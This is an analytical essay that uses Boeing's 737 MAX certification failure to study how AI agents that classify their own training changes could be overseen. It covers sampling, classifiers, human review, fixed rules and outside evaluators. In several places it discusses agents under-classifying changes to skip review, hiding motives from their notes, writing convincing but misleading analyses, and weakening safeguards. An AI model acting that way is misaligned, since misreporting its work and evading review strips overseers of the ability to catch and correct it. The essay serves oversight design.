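Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to be able to fly the MAX after a computer course, known as Level B training, that they could complete on a tablet in a few hours. Simulator training would have taken them off the flight schedule, and airlines had few MAX simulators. In a 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put the potential cost at nearly $400 million. That figure seems to include 115 planes Southwest had only an option to buy, and without them it would be about $280 million.

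The contract is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because the two most senior managers of the MAX program told the committee they were largely unaware of it. But the training goal was well known. Also in May 2013, the chief project engineer listed a change that MCAS had made necessary among the risks to Level B training, although he later told the committee he didn't recall MCAS being a concern.

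The pressure also reached the pilots who dealt with the FAA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), which suspended a fraud charge against Boeing in return for payments and reforms, quotes their messages in a statement of facts that Boeing accepted. One pilot wrote in December 2014 that losing Level B would "be thrown squarely on my shoulders", and that people would say he had cost Boeing tens of millions of dollars.

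### A label that outlived the original design

MCAS was originally a modest addition that could activate only in an extreme high-speed maneuver and move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also extended the speed range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which includes takeoff and landing speeds. An international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing had not updated its preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion.

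Accounts of who knew about the expansion largely agree. AIN (2020), an aviation news service, reported that the inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training said they did not. The U.S. Department of Justice also found that Boeing had told FAA staff responsible for airworthiness but not the training group.

On the morning that program leaders approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did. He knew by November, when he told a colleague after a simulator session that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the statement of facts, the two men then concealed the expansion of MCAS from the training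 group to protect the Level B decision. The statement records what Boeing admitted. It is not a court's finding against the pilot, whom a federal jury acquitted of fraud in 2022.

The prosecutors concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. The House committee blamed the company much more broadly, but acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether Boeing's handling of pilot information was intentional deception or poor judgment.

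Boeing also decided how dangerous an MCAS failure would be. It gave the system a less critical safety rating, which let it avoid more complex safety assessments, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counteract a failure, but in a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about this.

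In 2015, the FAA's training group listed six MAX systems that might call for simulator training, and MCAS was not among them. That may have been reasonable while the limit was 0.6 degrees. The more serious failure came a year later, when the software changed but its description wasn't updated. An AI agent that kept editing code after writing its screening analysis would leave a similar gap. A franker label might have made a difference. The international panel thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have required a separate paper on MCAS if they had fully understood it. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the pilots' main control over the nose.

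The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process itself therefore allowed a manufacturer's wording to draw the regulator's attention away from the software. The office still has an open recommendation to update the FAA's rule on changes to existing aircraft.

### What the penalty would have deterred

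Boeing's criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. By the formula, a penalty equal to the saving deters a company only if discovery is certain. The maximum fine in the sentencing range, $487.2 million, would have deterred Boeing only if the chance of discovery was at least 50%. With compensation for airlines and victims' families, the total came to about $2.5 billion, enough to deter if the chance of discovery was about 10%. But Boeing owed that compensation because planes had crashed and airlines had grounded their fleets, so it would have paid much less for misdescribing the software if the software had never caused an accident.

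The consequences also took years to arrive. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice determined that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention program. The Spanish blogger Wicho (2025) reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that a judge dropped the criminal case in November 2025 at the government's request, despite disagreeing. Payments from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates were only about to begin in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. A manager facing a deadline this month may give little weight to a penalty that could arrive eight years later.

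### What might push an AI system toward "minor"

An AI agent pays no fine and earns no profit, so the formula applies to it only if something else takes the place of money. Its training or instructions may push it to finish tasks without delay, it may adopt its operator's wish for speed, or it may have aims of its own. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these leads agents to misclassify training changes.

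Pressure to finish is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions. Suppose a developer trains an agent by giving it 1 point for completing a task and 0 for stopping to ask for review, and catches 2.5% of misclassifications. The penalty for getting caught would have to exceed 40 points to make asking worthwhile. A developer can use a much smaller penalty by checking every case in training, provided it knows the right answers. Anthropic had to guard against overeager helpfulness in Claude Code, which offers some support for this explanation. However, agents do sometimes stop to ask, as Claude did before deploying its repair. Models also miss risks that they have no reason to hide, so failing to notice a risk could produce many of the same errors.

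An operator's wishes could affect how an agent classifies a change, even without any special training. If an operator writes "we need this running tonight", the agent might choose the reading of "reward signal" that lets the run start. Safety instructions made agents more cautious in Tang and colleagues' tests, so an instruction that stresses speed could plausibly make them less cautious. The Boeing employee who approved the Speed Trim plan shows that people absorb an employer's wishes too, even with a formal duty to the regulator. An AI system may be easier to correct, because its developer can instruct it to refer doubtful cases, while a sentence in a manual does much less to remove an engineer's worry about a bonus.

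There is little evidence that agents misclassify changes to serve aims of their own. An agent with such aims might want a change to go through because it would weaken monitoring or shape later models. OpenAI's disclosure that two coding agents had weakened safeguards is consistent with this, but equally consistent with agents removing whatever blocked their task. Anthropic has said it did not see agents pursuing their own goals, but METR's doubts about the company's methods for detecting misalignment apply here too. The lack of known cases is therefore only mildly reassuring, particularly since a capable agent that wanted to hide a change would write a convincing analysis.

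The hypotheses predict different patterns of error, so a developer could test them.

| Explanation | Where under-classification should increase | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to finish | When asking means a long wait, whatever the operator writes | Rewarding a correct referral as much as a finished task |
| The operator's wish for speed | When the instructions stress a deadline | Keeping deadlines out of what the agent sees when it classifies |
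| Aims of its own | In changes to the agent's own monitoring or training, and perhaps only when the agent thinks nobody is testing it | Evidence that the agent cannot write or edit |
| Honest mistakes | In complicated changes, regardless of delay or instructions | Clearer definitions and better tools for tracing code |

A developer could test whether the prospect of delay leads an agent to under-classify changes by giving it 1,000 proposals whose correct class the developer already knows. In one round, a referral gets an instant answer, and in the other it means a 30-day wait. If the agent under-classifies 40 changes in the first round and 70 in the second, the delay probably caused the difference. A simple count of errors would not show this, because leaving something out usually makes a change look smaller, so even an agent with no motive to avoid referral would probably under-classify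 more often than it over-classified.

### The case for trusting an AI system more than a company

The test with 1,000 proposals is a good argument in the AI system's favor, because no regulator could run it on Boeing. Before relying on an agent, a developer can test it on imaginary proposals and have it repeat a decision with no memory of the first attempt and no deadline, all at little expense. Nobody can ask a manufacturer to certify 1,000 imaginary airplanes or make an engineer forget a decision.

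An AI agent's developer can also keep every prompt, every draft and a list of every file the agent read. The House committee's investigation took 18 months, about 600,000 pages of documents and two dozen interviews, and its best evidence of motive came from a few lines in an email and a database. A developer that finds one bad screening analysis can recheck all the agent's earlier ones, which sharply lowers the penalty needed for deterrence, as in the last row of the first table. The agent itself has no career at stake, and no colleague will blame it for losing Level B.

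Each of these advantages has a weakness. An engineer who signs a false analysis risks dismissal or prosecution, and fear of that keeps many people honest. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, so any deterrent has to come from its training. Complete records help only if they include the real reasons. Boeing's employees probably wrote theirs down because they didn't expect Congress to read them. If a developer penalizes an agent whenever its notes reveal a motive, the agent may learn to omit the motive and still act on it.

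The volume of proposals is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer runs 200 agents that each propose 10 changes a day (invented figures again), or 2,000 changes in total. In six hours, the agents would produce as many classifications as a typical US reactor produces screenings in a year. If 1% are wrong, the developer gets 20 misclassified changes a day. A reviewer who reads 50 analyses a day covers 2.5% of the total, so the chance of inspection is lower than in the original example, and it keeps falling as the developer adds agents.

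If AI reviews everything, the reviewer may be the same model that wrote the change and the analysis. Boeing's engineers at least disagreed with each other. In December 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and in June 2016 others raised questions about bad sensor data and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, in one case with the mistaken assurance that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty. But the questions remained in the files, where investigators could find them.

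When the same model edits the code, writes the analysis and reviews it, nobody may question whether a change is minor. If the model regards averaging scores as tidying data when it edits the code, it may well do so again in the other two roles. A second look by the same model can still help, as Tang and colleagues' verifier showed, but it probably helps more when the model overlooked a risk than when it misunderstood the rule. A shared misunderstanding is easy to correct once someone finds it, because one fix applies to every copy of the model.

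Finally, an AI agent earns no profit, but its developer does. The developer also decides how long reviews take, how many analyses people read, and whether training rewards an agent for asking. Every run that waits for a reviewer delays the developer's work, so the formula still applies to the developer. If an agent refers too many changes, the developer will notice the delays and has a reason to retrain it, but if the agent refers too few, the developer may notice only that work is moving quickly.

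## Who could classify the change instead

In each case in the table below, the proposer applied the test that determined whether its own change needed approval. The cases differ in who wrote that test, what records the proposer left, and how anyone discovered a mistake.

| Case | Who wrote the class | Who applied it | What they recorded | Who could check | How the error surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
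| San Onofre steam generators | The NRC, which also endorsed the industry's guidelines | Edison | A screening, and an evaluation of three items | NRC inspectors, by sampling | A tube leaked, and investigators then reread the files |
| Olympus's sealed duodenoscope | The FDA | Olympus | Any written reasons stayed in the company's files | FDA investigators, if they asked | Infections probably led the FDA to look for a clearance |
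| Boeing's MCAS software | The FAA | Boeing, including staff who acted for the FAA | A description of MCAS as an addition to an older system | FAA certification staff | Two planes crashed |
| Updates under FDA change plans | The maker, with the FDA's consent | The maker | Test results, compared with the plan's criteria | FDA inspectors, after release | No public case yet |
| Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Anthropic | Anthropic | A risk report, with public redactions | METR, with Anthropic's agreement | METR questioned the report while the answer was still uncertain |
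| The fine-tuning run | The developer | The AI agent | A form and a screening analysis | A reviewer, if the form led to one | Perhaps never |

At San Onofre and Boeing, the records that exposed the mistakes existed before the damage, but no outsider had read them closely enough. METR's dispute with Anthropic went better because METR read the private risk report before anything had gone wrong. An approver who wants a better arrangement has five main options, which can be combined.

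### The proposer classifies and an inspector samples

The proposer could keep classifying its own changes while inspectors read a random sample of those it screened out. This arrangement takes the least work, and US nuclear plants already use it. Suppose a proposer under-classifies 20 changes in a year and inspectors sample 5% of everything it screened out. The chance that all 20 escape the sample is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so inspectors have a 64% chance of reading at least one.

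Inspectors still have to recognize the fault. If an inspection finds only half of the faults, each bad change has a 97.5% chance of getting through, and the chance that inspectors find any of the 20 falls to 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). On average they would find one bad change every two years, which would mainly be useful as a reason to recheck the proposer's other work.

Real samples can be much smaller than 5%. An older NRC procedure required an inspection team to review at least 18 evaluations, screenings or applicability checks, while a site with two reactors produces about 2,850 screenings in three years. NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection* (2025) makes this sampling part of a broader inspection every four years, which also covers equipment and plant modifications. It allots about 420 hours per site for the whole inspection.

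Sampling is best at catching repeated mistakes, such as a team always filing one kind of edit under the wrong heading, because one is likely to turn up in the sample. It is bad at catching a single serious error, or one the inspector can't recognize. The 2009 sample included the steam generator package at San Onofre, and the inspectors passed it. Inspectors also review a change only after it has gone ahead. A developer can discard a badly trained model, but may already have built other models on it.

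### A separate AI model classifies from the change itself

An AI model can read every change, which no inspection team can do. If 20 of 1,000 proposals need approval, a classifier that misses 10% of them catches 18 and lets 2 through. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it adds 49 false alarms, so people review 67 proposals. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 17 hours, compared with 250 for all 1,000. But nearly three quarters of the flags are false, and reviewers may get used to approving flagged proposals without checking them carefully.

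Those error rates are assumptions, but Yan (2026) measured something comparable in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan had a Claude model sort the software tools that agents use by what they can do, such as deleting files or spending money, then simulated rules forbidding each kind of action. The model missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending its low-confidence answers to a person lowered the miss rate only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

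The model was also inconsistent on hard cases. When it classified 10 difficult tools ten times each, 5 received different action labels across runs, while 10 clear ones got the same labels every time. A developer could therefore have the model classify each change several times and send any split result to a person.

Yan's classifier read only each tool's name, description and input format, all supplied by the tool's developer. A misleading description might have caused it to misclassify a tool, though Yan didn't test that. A classifier for training changes should read the code instead. Claude Code's classifier comes closest to this design, since Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from it. That protects against slanted wording, but not against both models misreading the rule in the same way.

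### A person classifies every change

A knowledgeable person can ask what a condition is for, which is the best way to notice that dropping a low score changes what a model learns. But this takes time, and people often don't do it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular software projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and 16% were reviewed with some human involvement. Maintainers may have read some of the other pull requests without commenting.

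Developers' accounts of their own habits are more reassuring. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes than from human-written ones when uncertainty remained, and that they valued clear statements of who owned the code. The survey did not measure how they actually behaved.

Someone who classifies ten changes a week will probably do it better than someone who classifies a hundred a day. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Much of that gap must come from harmless commands that deserve approval, and users can reject a plan over a matter of taste. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue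 instead of preference.

Even a careful person easily misses what isn't on the page, as the NRC specialist did with Edison's screening in 2012.

### Software applies a fixed rule

A program needs very little computation to compare a measured quantity with a limit, and the proposer can't persuade it to change the result. The EU's one-third compute test is well suited to this kind of check. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a business system that raises the risk level whenever an AI agent's operation involves another brand's data. The rule was 100% accurate over four weeks, but that is true almost by definition because the program just applies the rule, so the figure can't show whether the rule measures the right thing.

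The system also escalated 23 of 1,247 actions unnecessarily. In one case, a manager at headquarters was entitled to look up several brands' inventory, but nobody had entered that permission for the manager's new role.

Fixed rules can also be used to track information as it moves between files. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built a monitor that records what an agent reads and writes, and which files were derived from others (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. Checking that step alone finds nothing wrong, because the tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the monitor's records link the attachment to the raw rows.

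The monitor caught 107 of 120 test violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. It caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 60% when the researchers removed the links between files and 64% when some records were missing.

A developer could apply this method to the phrase "reward signal". The grader writes its scores to a file, a script averages them, and training reads the result. If software traces that path, any edit along it counts as a change to the reward signal, whatever heading the agent puts it under. This would reduce the need to list the relevant files by hand, which the fingerprint version of the standing approval requires.

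A fixed rule still misses whatever its author didn't think to measure, such as the new ability in the FDA's patient monitor example.

### An outside body classifies

An outside body is the best remedy for a proposer that slants its descriptions, because it doesn't share the proposer's deadline. It is also the slowest option. The FDA took more than a year to clear Olympus's scope, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks and didn't classify any individual changes. If a developer's agents proposed 2,000 changes a day, six evaluators (the number METR has inside Anthropic) would each have to classify about 333 a day.

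Outside bodies can also repeat the proposer's mistakes, as some NRC officials thought would have happened if San Onofre had gone through a license review. Outside bodies are probably more useful for agreeing on the wording of a class, choosing which decisions to sample and settling doubtful cases. The FDA already does some of this when a manufacturer asks whether a change fits its plan.

### The fine-tuning run under each arrangement

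| Arrangement | What would probably happen | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent classifies, with 5% sampling | The run starts at once, with a 5% chance that somebody reads the analysis later | The inspector reads the analysis but not the code |
| A separate AI model | The model flags the run if it sees the edited code and what the code feeds into | It reads "reward signal" as narrowly as the agent did |
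| A person | A reviewer who opens the script stops the run | The reviewer skims the heading "data preprocessing" |
| A fixed rule | Software stops the run because the script lies between the grader and training | The developer measures only compute and data, and the run passes both checks |
| An outside body | The run waits, and an evaluator sends it for approval | The long wait gives the developer a reason to define fewer runs as needing a decision |

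### When the classifier is unsure

Any of these arrangements needs a default for cases where the evidence doesn't settle the class. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built gives one of three results (allowed, violation or unknown), and it reports missing evidence as unknown instead of safe. Blocking every unknown is cautious, but it also stops legitimate work. With some records missing, an agent finished 77% of its legitimate tasks under this policy, compared with roughly 90% when nothing blocked it.

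Yan's main experiment suggests that sending doubtful cases to a person may achieve little. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group wrote standing rules in advance. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that came back to them. This group blocked about 40% of out-of-scope actions, while people who had to approve or reject each action blocked 60%.

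For another group, an AI reviewer referred all seven out-of-scope actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some of these actions were hardly alarming. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and without that item the figure is 40%. Still, the failures came from the participants' decisions, not the AI reviewer's.

People are also reluctant to admit doubt when an AI system has given them an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, asking them about obscure details in films. Some could consult an AI model that was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a later experiment, some participants earned money for right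 answers and lost money for wrong ones. When money was at stake, people with the AI declined 8% of the questions, up from 2% without stakes, and people without the AI declined 41%.

Film trivia is very different from engineering, and the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Still, reviewers probably won't often tick an "unsure" box on a review form if the AI's classification already appears above it, so they should answer before seeing the classification.

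Defaults also determine who bears the burden of proof. US nuclear rules in the eCFR place that burden on the owner for full evaluations but don't require a record of screenings, so the lack of records on Edison's unlisted methods worked in Edison's favor. If a missing record counted as a missing approval, owners would have a strong reason to keep records.

An AI agent can meet a burden of proof too easily if words are enough, because it can write ten pages of fluent argument with almost no effort. The developer should ask for evidence that the agent can't produce just by writing. For the fine-tuning run, software outside the agent's control could take 1,000 sets of the grader's readings and compute the final scores with both the old code and the new. Any difference would mean that the reward signal had changed and that the run needed a reviewer. A perfect match would not quite prove that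 the signal was unchanged, since the 1,000 sets might not include the cases where the two versions differ. But an edit that drops the lowest reading would show up on the first answer whose readings varied.

### Planting known cases

A developer can measure any classifier, human or AI, by mixing in changes whose correct class it already knows. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is a good example. In addition to measuring overall block rates, Anthropic compared its auto mode classifier with human testers on each command. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The testers would therefore have added very little as a second check on auto mode.

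The number of planted cases limits what a developer can conclude about a classifier. If it catches all 29 planted changes, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of changes like them. Showing at the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

The planted cases also have to resemble real mistakes. A run that openly replaces the grader would test very little. It would be better to take a past change that reviewers sent for approval and have an AI model describe it as routine tidying, leaving out one important step. A capable classifier might recognize artificial cases and take more care with them, so it helps to build the planted cases from real proposals.

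Planted cases may also keep human reviewers alert. Hossain and colleagues tested people on proposals, half of which were violations, and they expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. At 20 violations per 1,000 proposals, a reviewer could go days without seeing one.

### Whether people merely ratify what AI writes

One objection to any arrangement in which a person makes the final decision is that the person will simply sign the AI's analysis. Medical experiments give this objection some support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

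Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained none.

People checking AI agents show a similar weakness. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they read a list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made participants faster and more confident, but not noticeably more accurate.

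People can also do poorly without AI-written analyses, so these results count for less against them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded and the creditor had asked to win by default. The court granted all 92 requests in one sample, although the researchers found that 6 had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and they had no AI to defer to.

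The researchers then had 66 law students check cases against seven legal requirements, a task much like screening a change against a written class. Half of the students also saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case files. These students were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than the others. They caught most of the system's mistakes but wrongly followed a few.

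The law students' results probably differed from the radiologists' mainly because the quotations let the students look up the passage, while the radiologists had no quick way to check a suggestion. But a quotation lets the reader check only what an analysis includes, so it offers little protection against omission. The system also had no stake in the cases, whereas an agent that screens its own change may have a reason to leave something out.

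Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. The volunteers approved 55% of the violations when they saw a short description, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. Arranging the same facts around the consequence of the action lowered the figure to 24.2%, although this further drop could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from showing people what the agent had done, so a reviewer needs the change record more than a better-written summary.

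Reading order also seems to matter. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products using AI summaries and customer reviews. The summaries influenced them more when shown first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had affected them. Shopping decisions are a weak guide to engineering ones, but with little extra effort a reviewer can read the code change and write down its class before opening the agent's analysis.

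In the calculation with 1,000 proposals, the classifier sent 18 of the 20 real violations to people and missed 2. If reviewers approved 24% of those 18, about 4 would get through, and at 55% about 10 would. Including the 2 missed by the classifier, the total would be 6 or 12. These totals are only illustrative, because the approval rates come from volunteers doing a different task. But at either rate, reviewers would let through more violations than the classifier did, so the developer would gain more by improving what reviewers see than by improving the classifier.
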